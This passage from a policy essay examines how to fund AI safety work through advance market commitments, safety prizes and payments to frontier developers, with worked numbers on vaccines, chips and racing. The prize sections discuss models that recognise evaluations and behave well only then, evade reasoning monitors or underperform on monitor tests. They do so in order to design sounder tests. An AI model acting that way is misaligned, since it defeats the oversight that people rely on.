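For a distant product, the companies know more than the sponsor about whether the idea will work. Wright identified this same gap in knowledge as the case for patents. The specification may also turn out to be wrong. Kremer and colleagues imagine that scientists wipe out the mosquitoes that carry malaria before anyone finishes the vaccine. If countries have to pay part of the price, they won't order a vaccine they no longer need, and the sponsor keeps its money. A sponsor that already knows what it is buying can rely less on whether buyers will pay part of the price.

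Political pressures tend to favour AMCs for products that are close to completion. Companies with an almost finished product have more reason to lobby for one, and politicians want results while still in office.

### What the vaccine programme achieved

By 2016, 60 of the 73 eligible countries had introduced the vaccine, and suppliers were shipping over 160 million doses a year. Kremer and colleagues credit the vaccine with saving about 700,000 lives. At the programme's initial prices, each year of healthy life gained cost only $83.

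The AMC was responsible for only some of the vaccine's benefit, however. To get closer to the AMC's own effect, Kremer and colleagues compare the rollout with that of a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. Gavi supported both vaccines over a similar period, but only the pneumococcal vaccine had an AMC. In Gavi's countries, its coverage caught up with the global rate almost five years faster than the rotavirus vaccine's did. At the rotavirus vaccine's pace, 67 million fewer infants would have received the pneumococcal vaccine.

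The comparison is imperfect. Snyder and colleagues point out that a change in funding priorities and early doubts about safety may have delayed the rotavirus vaccine. Gavi's *Pneumococcal AMC outcomes and impact evaluation* found that coverage was three to four times that of two other vaccines at the same stage, but noted that several other programmes and a strong recommendation from the World Health Organization had also helped.

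Kremer and colleagues accept that nobody knows when the vaccines would have reached poor countries without the AMC, or at what price. They argue that the vaccine was such good value that even a small chance of getting it to those countries sooner would have justified the money. That is a reason to spend $1.5 billion on getting the vaccine to more children, but it doesn't show that an AMC was a better way to do so than simply buying more doses.

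The final evaluation of the AMC, Gavi's *Mécanisme pilote de garantie de marché du vaccin conjugué contre le pneumocoque* (2021), drew on 71 interviews and found no evidence that vaccine development had sped up. The one new vaccine, from the Serum Institute of India, reached the market in 2020, five years later than planned. None of the manufacturers interviewed described the AMC as a catalyst for research.

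The evaluators found that annual supply grew from 3 million doses in 2010 to 150 million in 2017, and they credit the AMC with making manufacturers more confident about demand. GSK and Pfizer spent about $500 million on capacity, though they had planned at least some of this before the AMC began. Both also developed four-dose vials, which cut the cost of each dose.

The programme set no clear priority between supplying more doses and developing new vaccines. Gavi wanted both, but money for one left less for the other. Gavi also reports that there were shortages in the first three or four years, and that forecasts were so consistently optimistic that manufacturers lost confidence in them. The pilot is therefore fairly good evidence that an AMC can increase production of a product that is almost developed, but poor evidence that it can lead people to invent a new one.

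### Was $3.50 too much?

The MSF Access Campaign (2020), part of the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, considers the pneumococcal AMC flawed from the outset. A vaccine had been on sale since 2000, and the campaign believes poor countries went without it because of its price, not a lack of research. Other activists have objected that $3.50 was more than a dose cost to make.

Kremer and colleagues reply that the sponsor has to meet the lowest price a company will accept. This can be well above the manufacturing cost, because the company also has to pay for its factory and may fear that richer countries will demand the same low price. Offering slightly too much wastes some money, but offering too little could leave millions of children without a vaccine.

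The strength of this defence depends on what else the money could have bought. If the savings from paying $2 instead of $3.50 could have bought healthy years of life elsewhere for $1,638 each, then $3.50 was the better offer as long as the risk of the companies refusing $2 was above 1.5%. At $150 per healthy year, the risk would have to exceed 25%. A healthy year cost $83 through the vaccine itself, so $150 isn't far-fetched.

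The companies' later behaviour suggests that the sponsors could have paid less. Both stayed in the programme when the price fell to $2.90, and Kremer and colleagues concede that at least one would probably have accepted a lower price from the start. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, estimates the companies' return at 10% to 20% and notes that manufacturers with higher costs generally stayed out. Gavi's final evaluation found little price competition, probably because the Serum Institute's vaccine arrived so late and the subsidy depended on how many doses a company supplied, not the price it charged.

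A sponsor that doesn't know a supplier's costs may be right to pay a little extra. In one of Snyder and colleagues' simulations, a dose costs between $3 and $4 to make, and only the supplier knows the exact cost. If the sponsor raises the long-term price from $3.50 to $3.75, even a high-cost supplier takes part, and the expected net benefit rises from $7.5 billion to $8.7 billion.

### When a weaker reason to be first is useful

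Reserving money for later suppliers reduces what the first one can earn. Kremer and colleagues consider this a drawback for distant targets, because it weakens the incentive to be first, and the sponsor may need a much larger fund to get anyone to start. The 2004 proposal would have concentrated the money on a single supplier. For a malaria vaccine, concentrating the money may be worth the risk of a race, since people die with every year of delay.

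The same weakness is an advantage when rushing is dangerous. GSK and Pfizer's first contracts used only 30% of the pneumococcal fund, and ten years after the launch, the Serum Institute could still compete for $262 million. A company that needed another six months of trials would have lost six months of sales but could still have competed for the subsidy.

This worked because Gavi released the fund in stages. If the first two companies could have claimed all of it on the opening day, a company close behind them would have had good reason to rush.

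### Operation Warp Speed and Frontier

Paying several suppliers doesn't always slow them down. In May 2020 the American government launched Operation Warp Speed to get COVID-19 vaccines as soon as possible. It agreed to pay Pfizer about $2 billion for 100 million doses if its vaccine worked, and its orders with all companies came to $29.2 billion. It agreed a separate price for each order instead of setting one cap. It backed several vaccines so that one failure would not delay the programme, and it paid some companies to start production before their trials had finished.

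The first vaccine received emergency authorisation that December. Nobody knows how much the orders contributed, because demand was already enormous and the work built on decades of public research. But the programme saved time mainly by running steps in parallel that companies usually take one after another. The government accepted that it might have to throw doses away, and the regulator still required large trials. A sponsor who needs an AI safety tool quickly could likewise pay for production capacity early without shortening the tests.

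Frontier, which is unrelated to frontier AI, buys the removal of carbon dioxide from the air. Stripe, Alphabet, Shopify, Meta and McKinsey started it in 2022 with $925 million. It pays some young companies in advance to remove small amounts and signs larger contracts under which it pays only on delivery. In 2023, for example, its members agreed to pay Charm Industrial $53 million to remove 112,000 tons by 2030, or about $470 a ton. A ton removed by the tenth company helps the climate as much as one removed by the first, so Frontier has no reason to pay extra for finishing early.

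Frontier's approach works well when the target is distant and nobody knows the best way to reach it. But Frontier negotiates with each company, so it has to judge which ones are promising. An open offer at a fixed price avoids the need for that judgment, provided the sponsor can write the specification.

### Britain's order for AI chips

The first AMC for AI hardware is meant to promote economic growth, not safety. In November 2025, a minister's letter for the UK government (2025) promised to pay British companies up to £100 million for AI chips once the chips reached a performance benchmark. The UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI* raised the sum to £150 million in June 2026, for chips that run trained models and outperform the best hardware available. In December, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over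 £140 million in further support* (2026) announced contracts worth £146.8 million with three companies, Fractile, OLIX and Lumai. DSIT, the science department at the time, expected the first hardware to be in use in early 2028.

The government also provides push funding. The Cabinet Office's *Over £300 million of investment delivered in six months to reindustrialise Britain* (2026) lists £25 million for a laboratory where companies can test their chips and an £18 million programme for hardware security.

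Splitting the order among three companies gives each less reason to hurry than a single contract would. But the published terms reward only performance, and the minister responsible called AI hardware "a race Britain can win". Better chips for running models also help frontier developers, whose AI agents increasingly do research, though the order is too small to change these developers' pace much. The order shows that a government can announce an AMC for AI hardware and sign contracts within about a year. A later round could require chips that resist tampering or let an inspector confirm what they are running.

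### What an AI safety commitment could buy

Delaney's proposed device would let a data centre run AI models but not train them. One way to build it is to limit traffic between groups of chips. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange huge amounts of data, whereas a small group can run a finished model, so the limit would block most large training runs and leave ordinary use almost unchanged. Such a device is a long way off, because researchers keep finding ways to train with less communication, and the owner of a data centre has plenty of time and privacy to tamper with it.

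Demand is a bigger problem than engineering. A company that has paid for a data centre won't willingly give up the ability to train on it. Governments could create demand by requiring the device in some data centres, perhaps under an international agreement to limit training. Snyder and colleagues argue that whoever has the most control over a risk should insure the others against it. By that reasoning, governments should guarantee some purchases, because they have more control than suppliers over whether such a rule comes into force.

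Audit tools are a nearer-term target for an advance market commitment. They would let an outside inspector test a model, or check how a developer had used its chips, without copying the weights or seeing trade secrets. Auditors, governments, and developers that have promised outside audits might buy them. Because software costs almost nothing to copy, a payment for each copy would be easy to abuse, so the sponsor could pay for each completed audit instead.

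The sponsor could also buy secure computing, meaning servers that protect model weights from thieves, including dishonest employees and foreign governments. Parts of this technology exist, and developers already have reasons to buy it, so a subsidy should go only to protection beyond what they would pay for anyway. Of the three products, this is the most likely to speed up frontier AI. Anthropic delayed a training run for more than a month to strengthen its defences, and it might have started sooner if it could have bought secure servers ready-made. The sponsor should take this speedup into account, though better security may well justify it.

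### A contract for 100,000 devices

Suppose several governments create a $300 million fund for 100,000 devices, each of which prevents training on one server. That is $3,000 a device, so a supplier that commits to 30,000 devices can earn up to $90 million.

Each device costs $2,000 to make, and the contract caps its price at $2,000, so the subsidy has to pay for the research and the factory, which cost the supplier $60 million. If the supplier sells all 30,000 devices, it makes a profit of $30 million. It breaks even at 20,000 and loses $15 million if it sells only 15,000.

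If the governments never require the device and nobody orders one, the supplier loses the full $60 million. A guarantee to buy 20% of its devices (6,000) at the subsidised price would bring in $30 million, leaving $18 million after manufacturing costs to offset that loss. A cautious supplier might want a larger guarantee.

The table shows how the fund might pay three suppliers that qualify at different times.

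| Supplier | Qualifies | Devices committed | Maximum subsidy | Devices sold | Subsidy paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | First | 30,000 | $90 million | 30,000 | $90 million |
| B | Six months later | 30,000 | $90 million | 20,000 | $60 million |
| C | Two years later | 20,000 | $60 million | 20,000 | $60 million |

The governments keep the remaining $90 million. Supplier C receives the same $3,000 a device as supplier A, despite arriving two years later.

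If supplier B spends an extra month on tests, it receives its subsidy a month later, which costs it at most $0.4 million at a discount rate of 5% a year. If instead the first supplier to qualify received the whole $300 million, and a month's delay lowered B's chance of being first by 5 percentage points, the same tests would cost B an expected $15 million.

A supplier could still try to shut out its rivals by committing to all 100,000 devices on the first day. The sponsor can prevent this by limiting each supplier to 30,000 and fining any that fail to deliver what buyers order. It can also hold a new round every six months and reserve part of the fund for each one, so that a supplier that misses one round only has to wait for the next.

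### Choosing the other terms

The specification should describe what the product does, not how it works. Kremer and colleagues warn that companies will lobby for wording that fits their own design and excludes their rivals'. For this device, the sponsor could require that a server run existing models at 95% of its normal speed but take at least a hundred times longer than normal to train a large model. When training methods change, the sponsor can tighten the requirements for later rounds, but changing them for a supplier that has already built its factory would bring back the hold-up problem.

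Someone must certify that a product meets the specification. The World Health Organization does this for vaccines, but no organization has similar authority over AI safety hardware. The certifier should be independent of suppliers and frontier developers, and should earn the same whether a product passes or fails. It should hire skilled attackers to test products, because a device that works in normal use may still be easy to defeat. Some flaws will appear only after installation, so the sponsor could hold back $1,000 of each $3,000 until a device has worked in a data centre for a year without anyone defeating its design.

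The buyer's own payment is harder to set. Kremer and colleagues calculate that in the vaccine programme, an increase in vaccinations of less than 5% would have justified eliminating the $0.20 payment, even on the assumption least favourable to doing so. If data centres paid only $500 for the device, more might install it, but the sponsor would have to cover the other $1,500. For 100,000 devices, that adds $150 million to the $300 million fund. But a buyer that pays nothing may collect devices and leave them in a warehouse.

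Low demand is also weaker evidence that the device is ineffective than it would be for most products. The device protects people outside the data centre, so an owner might refuse even a very effective one. Government orders are a better test because governments have more reason to care about that protection.

Vivid Economics' *Advance market commitments for low-carbon development* distinguishes guarantees of price, quantity and revenue. With only a guaranteed price, the supplier still risks having no buyers. That risk is tolerable for audit tools if the law requires the audits. For the training device, the sponsor would have to guarantee a minimum quantity.

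A ten-year supply contract is too long for hardware that may be obsolete in three years. The sponsor could instead require repairs, security updates and replacement parts at prices agreed in advance, for as long as the server stays in use.

Suppliers also have to believe that the fund will have the money to pay them. The World Bank guaranteed the pneumococcal fund, and the 2021 evaluation found the guarantee expensive but necessary at the start, when Gavi was small. A new AI fund would be in a similar position and could put the full $300 million into an account that it can't withdraw from early.

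### Signs of failure

A sponsor can watch for several warning signs, some of which appeared in the vaccine programme.

| Warning sign | Likely problem | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Every qualifying product was already in late development | The fund pays for work that would have happened anyway | Pay only for extra output, or choose a more distant target |
| Products qualify but nobody orders them | Buyers gain too little from using them | Require them in publicly funded data centres, or close the fund |
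| One supplier holds most of the fund | Rivals have to rush for what is left | Lower the limit on each supplier and reserve more for later |
| Orders repeatedly fall short of forecasts | Suppliers stop trusting the sponsor and build less | Publish the assumptions and guarantee more purchases |
| Prices stay high after new suppliers enter | The subsidy rewards volume and not a low price | Give more of each later round to cheaper suppliers |
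| Researchers defeat a certified product | The test was too easy | Stop payments until the supplier fixes the flaw |
| Developers start training sooner because the product exists | The product is speeding up frontier AI | Offer the subsidy only to developers that accept a limit on speed |

### A commitment to buy capable AI

A government could use the same kind of contract for AI itself, for example by promising $30 billion for services from models that can run a laboratory without human help. This would add to the race even if the government split the money evenly.

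An advance market commitment (AMC) makes up for a lack of customers, but frontier AI developers already have customers. Anthropic alone sells about $17 billion of services a quarter. The vaccine AMC succeeded mainly by giving companies the confidence to expand production. For AI developers, expanding production means building more data centres, and many of the chips that serve customers can also train the next model. A binding government order would help a developer borrow the money to buy those chips.

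In Gan's formula, splitting the $30 billion equally among three developers lowers the racing hurdle slightly, from 8.3% to 7.9% a month. But the promise could attract competitors, and with a fourth evenly matched developer on the same terms, the hurdle would be about 10.1%. The formula leaves out the extra computing power that the orders would help finance.

Dividing the money by capacity, as the vaccine contract did, would be worse than dividing it equally, because the developer with the most chips would receive the most money to buy more chips. A government that needs AI services can buy them at the market price once they exist, and switch suppliers when a safer model appears.

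## Setting up a safety prize

A purchase commitment suits products that a supplier can sell many times. Much safety research instead produces a single finding that everyone can use once it is public, such as a new way to detect when a model is deceiving its users. A sponsor can pay for such a finding with a prize.

### What four contests paid

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, an American non-profit, ran a contest on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means getting a model to report information it has. Suppose an AI system guards a diamond, and a thief takes it and hangs a picture of it in front of the camera. The system may have information showing that the diamond is gone. But if people trained it by checking its answers against the camera feed, it may have learned to answer as someone watching the feed would, and say that the diamond is still there. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*,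 the center offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a training strategy that survived every counterexample it had published.

The Inverse Scaling Prize, also in 2022, offered money for tasks on which language models do worse as they get larger, since such tasks may reveal that training encourages unwanted behaviour. The organisers gave eleven third prizes of $5,000, but wrote in *Inverse Scaling Prize Second Round Winners* that they had not found the kind of serious long-term problem that would have earned the $100,000 grand prize.

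The Center for AI Safety, another American non-profit, ran SafeBench to find new standard tests of AI safety. It set the dates a year ahead in *$250k in Prizes SafeBench Competition Announcement* and reported eight winners in *AI Safety Newsletter #53*.

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, was far larger. Teams built AI systems that find and repair flaws in software, and DARPA planted flaws in real programs so it could count how many each system found. In the final, the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43.

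| Contest | Sum on offer | Entries | Paid | Was the top prize awarded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELK, 2022 | Up to $50,000 per proposal | 197 | $274,000 | No, the largest award was $20,000 |
| Inverse Scaling Prize, 2022 | $250,000 | 99 | $55,000 | No |
| SafeBench, 2024–25 | $250,000 | Nearly 100 | $250,000 | Yes |
| AI Cyber Challenge, 2023–25 | $29.5 million | Seven finalists | $29.5 million | Yes, $4 million |

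SafeBench and the AI Cyber Challenge promised their money to the best entries, so they paid it all. The other two contests reserved their top prizes for work that met a high standard, and no entry did. That saved the Inverse Scaling sponsor $195,000, while the smaller prizes still gave people a reason to enter. None of these results shows what the entrants would have done without a contest.

Interest can fade when a contest is repeated. According to *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize*, an earlier contest that paid out $50,000 in total attracted 40 entries in its first round, then 37, 12 and 10 in the next three. Its organisers thought it lacked prestige, and running it took a lot of their time.

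### Prizes on offer in late 2026

SFC is offering the largest current prize, $5 million to $20 million, for supervised inspections between frontier developers. 杨 reports that the investor Jaan Tallinn will provide at least $5 million. Tallinn will also add one dollar for every two that other funders contribute, up to another $5 million.

The Corrigibility Research Fund gives smaller awards for finished work on corrigibility, which is an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. In *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work* (Harms, 2026), the fund's manager announced $48,000 in awards, after awarding $27,000 in July, and hoped to give more than $60,000 in December. The University of Cambridge is also inviting research on how AI systems treat one another, with a first prize of $20,000 and a deadline of 1 May 2027 (Cambridge Digital Minds, *Inter-AI Morality Prize*).

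These sums are tiny next to the multibillion-dollar prizes people have proposed this year. A sponsor considering a prize that large has more to lose from a badly chosen rule.

### The goal

Delaney thinks the best target is probably verification technology, which gives outsiders reliable evidence of how a developer uses its chips and models. Researchers already agree on some tools that would help, and a sponsor can specify them in detail. It could pay for a working prototype of the device that stops a data centre from training models, and leave large orders to a purchase commitment. It could also pay for zero-knowledge proofs, which would let a developer prove that a training run stayed below an agreed size without revealing the model or the data. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that a workshop on such methods drew more than 100 researchers and engineers in May, so there are people who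 could enter.

Alignment is much harder to specify. Delaney doubts that anyone can yet write a technical definition of a solution, even for a narrow part of the problem. If a sponsor asks for a model that gives no false answers to 10,000 questions, it may get a model that is honest about those questions and little else.

Delaney puts AI control somewhere between the two. Control means limiting the harm a model can do even if it is working against its users. Entrants could use a weak model to build a monitor that flags harmful actions by a stronger model that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave. The sponsor would set a minimum reliability and a limit on computing power.

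A goal can also go out of date. Many researchers once hoped to understand models with sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's internal activity into simpler features, but interest in them has declined. A prize for better sparse autoencoders might have kept people working on them too long. The sponsor should name the result it wants and let entrants choose the method.

A 2022 Rethink Priorities study of very large alignment prizes, which took a researcher about 16 hours, recommends launching such a prize only if nearly all alignment researchers accept the question, the intended entrants respond well to it, and a sceptic has tried to find flaws in it. A sponsor that skips these checks may first learn of a problem when most entries exploit the same loophole, or when capable outsiders say they don't understand what the sponsor wants.

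### The test

Entrants who know the test can prepare for it without solving the underlying problem. The K Prize, a contest for AI programmers, prevents this by collecting its test problems after entries close (Konwinski, *K Prize round one closed; what's next*, 2025). The organisers of the Inverse Scaling Prize checked entries on models they had held back (*Inverse Scaling*, 2023).

Teams can also beat a test by trying repeatedly. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes an abstract reasoning contest in which teams submitted an average of ten entries each. If a bad system has a 10% chance of passing a safety test by luck, a team that tries 20 independent versions has an 88% chance that at least one passes. Limiting each team to two entries reduces this to 19%.

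Even a secret test that allows one attempt is weak evidence that a model is safe, because the model may recognise it as a test. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated (quoted in Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*). In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. This doesn't prove that Astra is unsafe, since a model can recognise a test and still behave the same way elsewhere.

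Suppose half of the models teams might submit are safe. Safe models pass the test 95% of the time and unsafe ones 10% of the time, so a model that passes has a 90% chance of being safe. Now suppose unsafe models recognise the test 80% of the time, and always behave well when they do. They then pass 82% of the time, and a model that passes has only a 54% chance of being safe, barely more than the 50% chance it had before the test.

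A contest for monitors avoids part of this problem, because the sponsor knows which actions are harmful and can count how many each monitor catches. But the misbehaving model has to perform at its full ability. If it recognises the test and underperforms, the monitors will look better than they are.

A formal proof sets out every step in a language that a computer can check, so its validity doesn't depend on how a model behaves while someone is watching. A sponsor could, for example, pay for a proof that a program guarding a model's weights never sends them to an unapproved address. But the proof would cover only the statement that the sponsor wrote down. It might assume that the chips work correctly, and a thief could attack the chips. Similarly, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof was correct but seems to meet the prize's terms only through a loophole.

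Proofs are a good goal for prizes in secure software and verification, but a poor one for alignment as a whole, because nobody has formally defined what it means for a model to share people's aims. A sponsor can check any test by asking someone new to write another set of cases. If the winners do much worse on those, the test was too easy to game.

### The judges

People have to judge any result that a computer can't check. For Delaney's grand prize, a panel of safety researchers would do this, and the outcome depends heavily on how many of them must agree. Suppose each of seven judges recognises a real solution 80% of the time. If they judge independently, all seven accept it only 21% of the time, but at least five accept it 85% of the time. If each judge wrongly accepts a false solution 20% of the time, at least five do so in about 0.5% of cases. Real judges read the same papers and share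 blind spots, so the risk of a mistake is higher. Awarding this prize would signal to the world that alignment is solved, so a sponsor may reasonably insist on near unanimity, even though the prize might then never pay out.

A single judge is cheaper and faster. Harms chose the corrigibility awards alone and warned readers not to take the exact sums too seriously. Using one judge seems fine for small awards to finished work, but if a large prize were announced in advance, entrants would study the judge's opinions and write to please the judge. Rethink Priorities adds that outsiders are unlikely to spend months on a problem when the only standard is whether a few alignment researchers like the answer.

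Good judges are also scarce. Sophie Kim and Ady Mehta estimate that only 30 to 60 people worldwide do serious AI safety grantmaking, and a contest would draw its judges from much the same group. Delaney hopes AI systems will later be able to help evaluate entries. These systems could sort entries and check calculations, but a sponsor shouldn't let a model decide whether a method makes models reliable if the model's own reliability is unknown.

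The judges should be independent of whoever supplies the money. Delaney suggests that employees of AI companies could endow a prize that outsiders judge, so that taking the industry's money would do less damage to winners' reputations. The Center for AI Safety's *Competition Terms*, written for a contest sponsored by Scale AI, exclude Scale's employees and contractors from winning and make the judges' decisions final. A sponsor could improve on this by letting entrants correct factual errors before the decision. If judges can't explain why they rejected an entry, or if most winners are their colleagues, good researchers will stop entering.

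### Who may enter

A prize for the first safe advanced AI system adds directly to the race between frontier developers, while a prize for outside researchers adds little. In the example used for the racing hurdle, three developers each have an expected stake of $200 billion. If a sponsor offers $5 billion to the first to succeed, and a month's lead raises a developer's chance of winning by 20 percentage points, finishing a month sooner is worth another $1 billion. This raises the hurdle from 8.3% to about 9.8% a month. Requiring the system to be safe helps only if the judges can tell safe systems from unsafe ones, which is what current tests do least well.

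Excluding frontier developers rules out the researchers with the best access to new models, though some may still enter under a friend's name. A sponsor that wants to admit them can require everyone to use models that were already public when the contest opened, so that building a new one gives no advantage. A famous prize, like the "Amodei-Altman Alignment Award" Delaney jokes about, could also start a contest for prestige between companies that don't need the money.

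AI agents can now enter prize contests too. FQxI's *I Paid the Clanker* describes how an AI agent claimed $100 in September 2026 that the physicist Garrett Lisi had offered in 2007 to anyone who found sign errors in some online notes. Agents could submit more plausible entries than the judges can check. They could also turn a prize for a formal proof into a contest over who can afford the most computing power, since OpenAI used about 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem. A sponsor can limit entries and computing costs, and require a named person or organisation to take responsibility for each entry.

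Rethink Priorities is concerned that if most entrants already work on alignment, the prize only moves them from one problem to another. Its study quotes the researcher Marie Buhl, who doubts that money will attract the best newcomers, because established computer scientists already earn well and would give up a lot by switching fields. The sponsor can ask entrants what they worked on before, and change its publicity if hardly any of them are new to alignment.

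### When to pay

Prizes favour people who can afford to work without pay. One person who didn't enter the AI Alignment Prize said that a winning entry would have taken about a month, which their job didn't allow. Larger projects are riskier. If a team must spend $200,000 for a 10% chance of winning $3 million, its expected profit is $100,000, but it has a 90% chance of losing the full $200,000.

Grants can cover part of that cost. UK AISI has announced the first 60 grants from its Alignment Project. Delaney suggests combining grants with prizes. The company Martian did this when it offered $1 million for research on how language models write code, split between grants and awards for finished work. Prizes for partial results also pay researchers some of the money earlier.

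Delaney argues that sponsors with fast-growing investments gain by paying later, when they may have more than twice as much money. A reader of the essay replied that this works only if the sponsor expects higher returns than the entrants do. If both can double their money in a year, $2 million next year is worth no more to an entrant than $1 million today.

Entrants also have to believe that the sponsor will still have the prize money when someone wins. The FTX Future Fund suggested several alignment problems that might deserve large prizes, but the company behind it went bankrupt in November 2022. A sponsor can reassure entrants by putting the money in a separate account before the contest opens.

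Retrospective awards let the sponsor see how a result has held up. This would have been useful for the Inverse Scaling Prize. In one winning task, models had to judge whether a bet had been wise, regardless of how it turned out, and larger models had done worse than smaller ones. GPT-4, released less than five months after the contest closed, reversed the trend.

Another reader of Delaney's essay proposed a much larger hindsight prize. Each year from 2027 to 2036 would be judged ten times, once in each of the following ten years, and each time a different jury would award $10 million to whoever did most to make things go well in the year being judged. Payments would start in 2028, peak at $100 million in 2037, end in 2046 and total $1 billion. A team would gain almost nothing by finishing a month earlier, and the standard would be hard to game because later juries would apply it with more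 evidence.

But a team that won all ten awards for one year's work would receive the $100 million over ten years. At a discount rate of 5% a year, that is worth $77 million at the end of the year in which the work was done, but only $31 million to a team that needs cash and discounts at 30%. The juries might also decide that a more capable model had done the most good, in which case the prize would reward the frontier race. The reader who proposed the prize thinks its success depends on choosing the juries well and getting them to describe in advance what they would count as good.

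A larger prize may not attract much more work. Rethink Priorities guesses that a well-run alignment prize would attract about 175,000 hours of research, a fortieth of its estimate for the Millennium Prizes. A $1 billion prize would therefore cost about $5,700 per hour of research. If a $100 million prize attracted 80% as much work, it would cost about $710 per hour. These are rough guesses, and Rethink Priorities later called the Millennium Prizes a doubtful comparison because mathematicians compete for them partly for prestige. Still, the estimates are a good reason to start with several smaller contests.

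A safety prize should have a fixed closing date. The Alignment Research Center at first reserved the right to close its ELK contest early, and one commenter on *Prizes for ELK proposals* wrote that this made them much more hesitant to start. The center later set a deadline.

### The publication rule

A sponsor can discourage secrecy and duplicated work by paying for partial results and well-documented failures if the team publishes them. The Alignment Research Center offered money for new counterexamples as well as new proposals, so people could earn it by showing why an idea didn't work.

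It also reserved the right to publish an entrant's idea, with credit, alongside a counterexample that later entries would also have to survive. This saved others from repeating the mistake, but it slightly rewarded speed by making the contest harder for later entrants. A sponsor can avoid this by fixing the standard on the opening day and applying later discoveries only to the next round.

The rules should explicitly allow entrants to publish early. Another ELK commenter wanted to post an idea immediately so that people could discuss it, but wasn't sure whether that would forfeit the prize. If researchers suddenly stop publishing after a contest opens, the rules are probably encouraging secrecy.

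Researchers share ideas more readily when they can also share the credit. One ELK winner, commenting on *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, estimated that they would have been half as likely to have their idea without an earlier comment by Scott Viteri. The winner suggested giving Viteri a quarter of the award, and believed the center had done so. A sponsor can reserve a share of the prize for earlier work and ask every winner to name what they relied on.

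### A sample rule sheet

These terms are for a contest to build monitors that catch harmful actions by AI agents. The purse is $10 million a round.

| Rule | Terms |
|---|---|
| Goal | Build a monitor that flags harmful actions by a stronger AI model |
| Minimum standard | Catch at least 95% of harmful actions, flag at most 1 in 1,000 harmless ones, and use at most 5% of the computing power of the model it monitors |
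| Test | Independent attackers write the test cases after entries close. Each team may submit two monitors |
| Judges | Seven paid experts with no financial tie to the sponsor, the entrants or a frontier developer. Five must agree that an entry meets the standard. They publish their reasons |
| Who may enter | Anyone except frontier developers, their staff, and the staff and relatives of the sponsor and judges. Entrants may use AI tools, but only models that were public on the opening day |
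| Dates | The contest opens on 1 March 2027 and closes on 1 March 2028. Judges announce the winners on 1 June 2028. A second round closes a year later |
| Starting grants | $50,000 each for 20 teams that could not otherwise take part |
| Partial results | $50,000 each for up to 20 useful findings or documented failures that teams publish by 1 September 2027 |
| Final prizes | $2 million for the best monitor, $1 million for the second and $250,000 for each of the next eight. Every winner must meet the minimum standard |
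| Retrospective awards | $2 million in June 2030 for the work that proved most useful, including entries that won nothing and earlier work that winners relied on |
| Running costs | $1 million for judges and attackers |
| Publication | Teams may publish at any time without losing eligibility. Winners release their code and a free licence before payment, but report dangerous flaws privately first |
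| Unspent money | The sponsor adds it to the starting grants for the next round |

A team that finishes in June 2027 earns no more than one that finishes the following February. The second round also reduces the rush before the deadline, because a team that needs more time can enter a year later.

The limit on false alarms is strict because harmful actions are rare. If 10 actions in 100,000 are harmful, a monitor that just meets the standard will catch nine or ten of them and raise about 100 false alarms, few enough for people to check. A limit of 1 in 100 would allow about 1,000 false alarms, and the people checking them might soon start to ignore the monitor.

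## Paying frontier developers that meet a safety standard

A contest for outside researchers can produce better safety tools, but frontier developers decide whether to use them, and using them may take time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that companies that invest heavily in reducing risk may fall behind those that put speed first. It also finds little evidence on how well voluntary safety measures work in the long run. A sponsor could compensate developers for the lost time by paying those that meet a safety standard. Because this money would go to companies that are racing, the terms of payment are especially important.

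### The same sum paid two ways

The three developers used to explain the racing hurdle will each be worth $100 billion if there is no catastrophe, and the winner will be worth $300 billion more. A sponsor promises another $300 billion to developers that meet a safety standard. The sponsor will pay when they finish, and only if no catastrophe has happened. It can give the whole sum to the first developer to finish, or $100 billion to each of the three.

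The table applies Gan's formula to these promises. Gan does not report the two $300 billion cases or put a price on the last one. The figures for research and catastrophe come from Gan's results for races with the same or similar hurdles.

| Reward | Prize share (π) | Racing hurdle (a month) | Computing power used for capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
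| $300 billion to the first finisher | 0.67 | 10.8% | 95% | 81% |
| $100 billion to each developer | 0.33 | 5.8% | 11% to 25% | 53% to 66% |
| $200 billion to each developer | 0.25 | 4.5% | 8% | 49% |

Both ways of spending $300 billion raise each developer's expected stake from $200 billion to $300 billion. As before, a month's delay lowers a developer's chance of winning by 1.67 percentage points. If the first finisher takes the whole reward, winning is worth $600 billion more than losing, so the delay costs $10 billion, or 3.3% of the $300 billion stake. With an equal split, winning is still worth only $300 billion more than losing, so the delay costs $5 billion, or 1.7% of the stake.

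Halving the contest's part of the hurdle takes $600 billion, twice the commercial prize. By autumn 2026, Anthropic alone had promised to spend about one and a half times that amount on purchases and leases.

The first-finisher figure may be too low, because a month's lead could matter more for the sponsor's reward than for the commercial prize.

The equal split has weaknesses too. It works by giving developers more to lose, so the sponsor has to pay at the end. A developer paid in advance could spend the money on chips for its next model and would have no payment left to lose. A large promise could also attract competitors. If a fourth evenly matched developer joined and the sponsor promised it $100 billion too, the hurdle would rise from 5.8% to 7.1%, which would cancel more than half of the improvement.

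A $1 billion fund can't slow the race by paying developers that meet a safety standard. Lowering the hurdle by one percentage point would take about $92 billion. In the example, taking a month longer than its rivals costs a developer about $5.5 billion, before counting any gain in safety. Split among three developers, $1 billion would compensate each for less than two days of delay.

The fund could pay for a longer wait if all three developers waited together, since none would fall behind. Each would then lose only $0.5 billion a month, and the fund could cover about 20 days. But a developer that secretly kept working for those 20 days would gain over $3 billion, so the payment is too small to sustain such an agreement. A fund of this size would be better spent on specific tests and safeguards that take developers little time.

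### Safer developers may race faster

Racing developers speed up when safety research becomes more productive, and also when they give it more computing power. In Gan's model, raising the share of computing power that every developer spends on safety research from 5% to 10% increased the share spent on capability research from 50% to 59% and reduced the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 67.5%. Raising the safety share to 25% increased the capability share to 75% and reduced the probability of catastrophe only to 53.6%.

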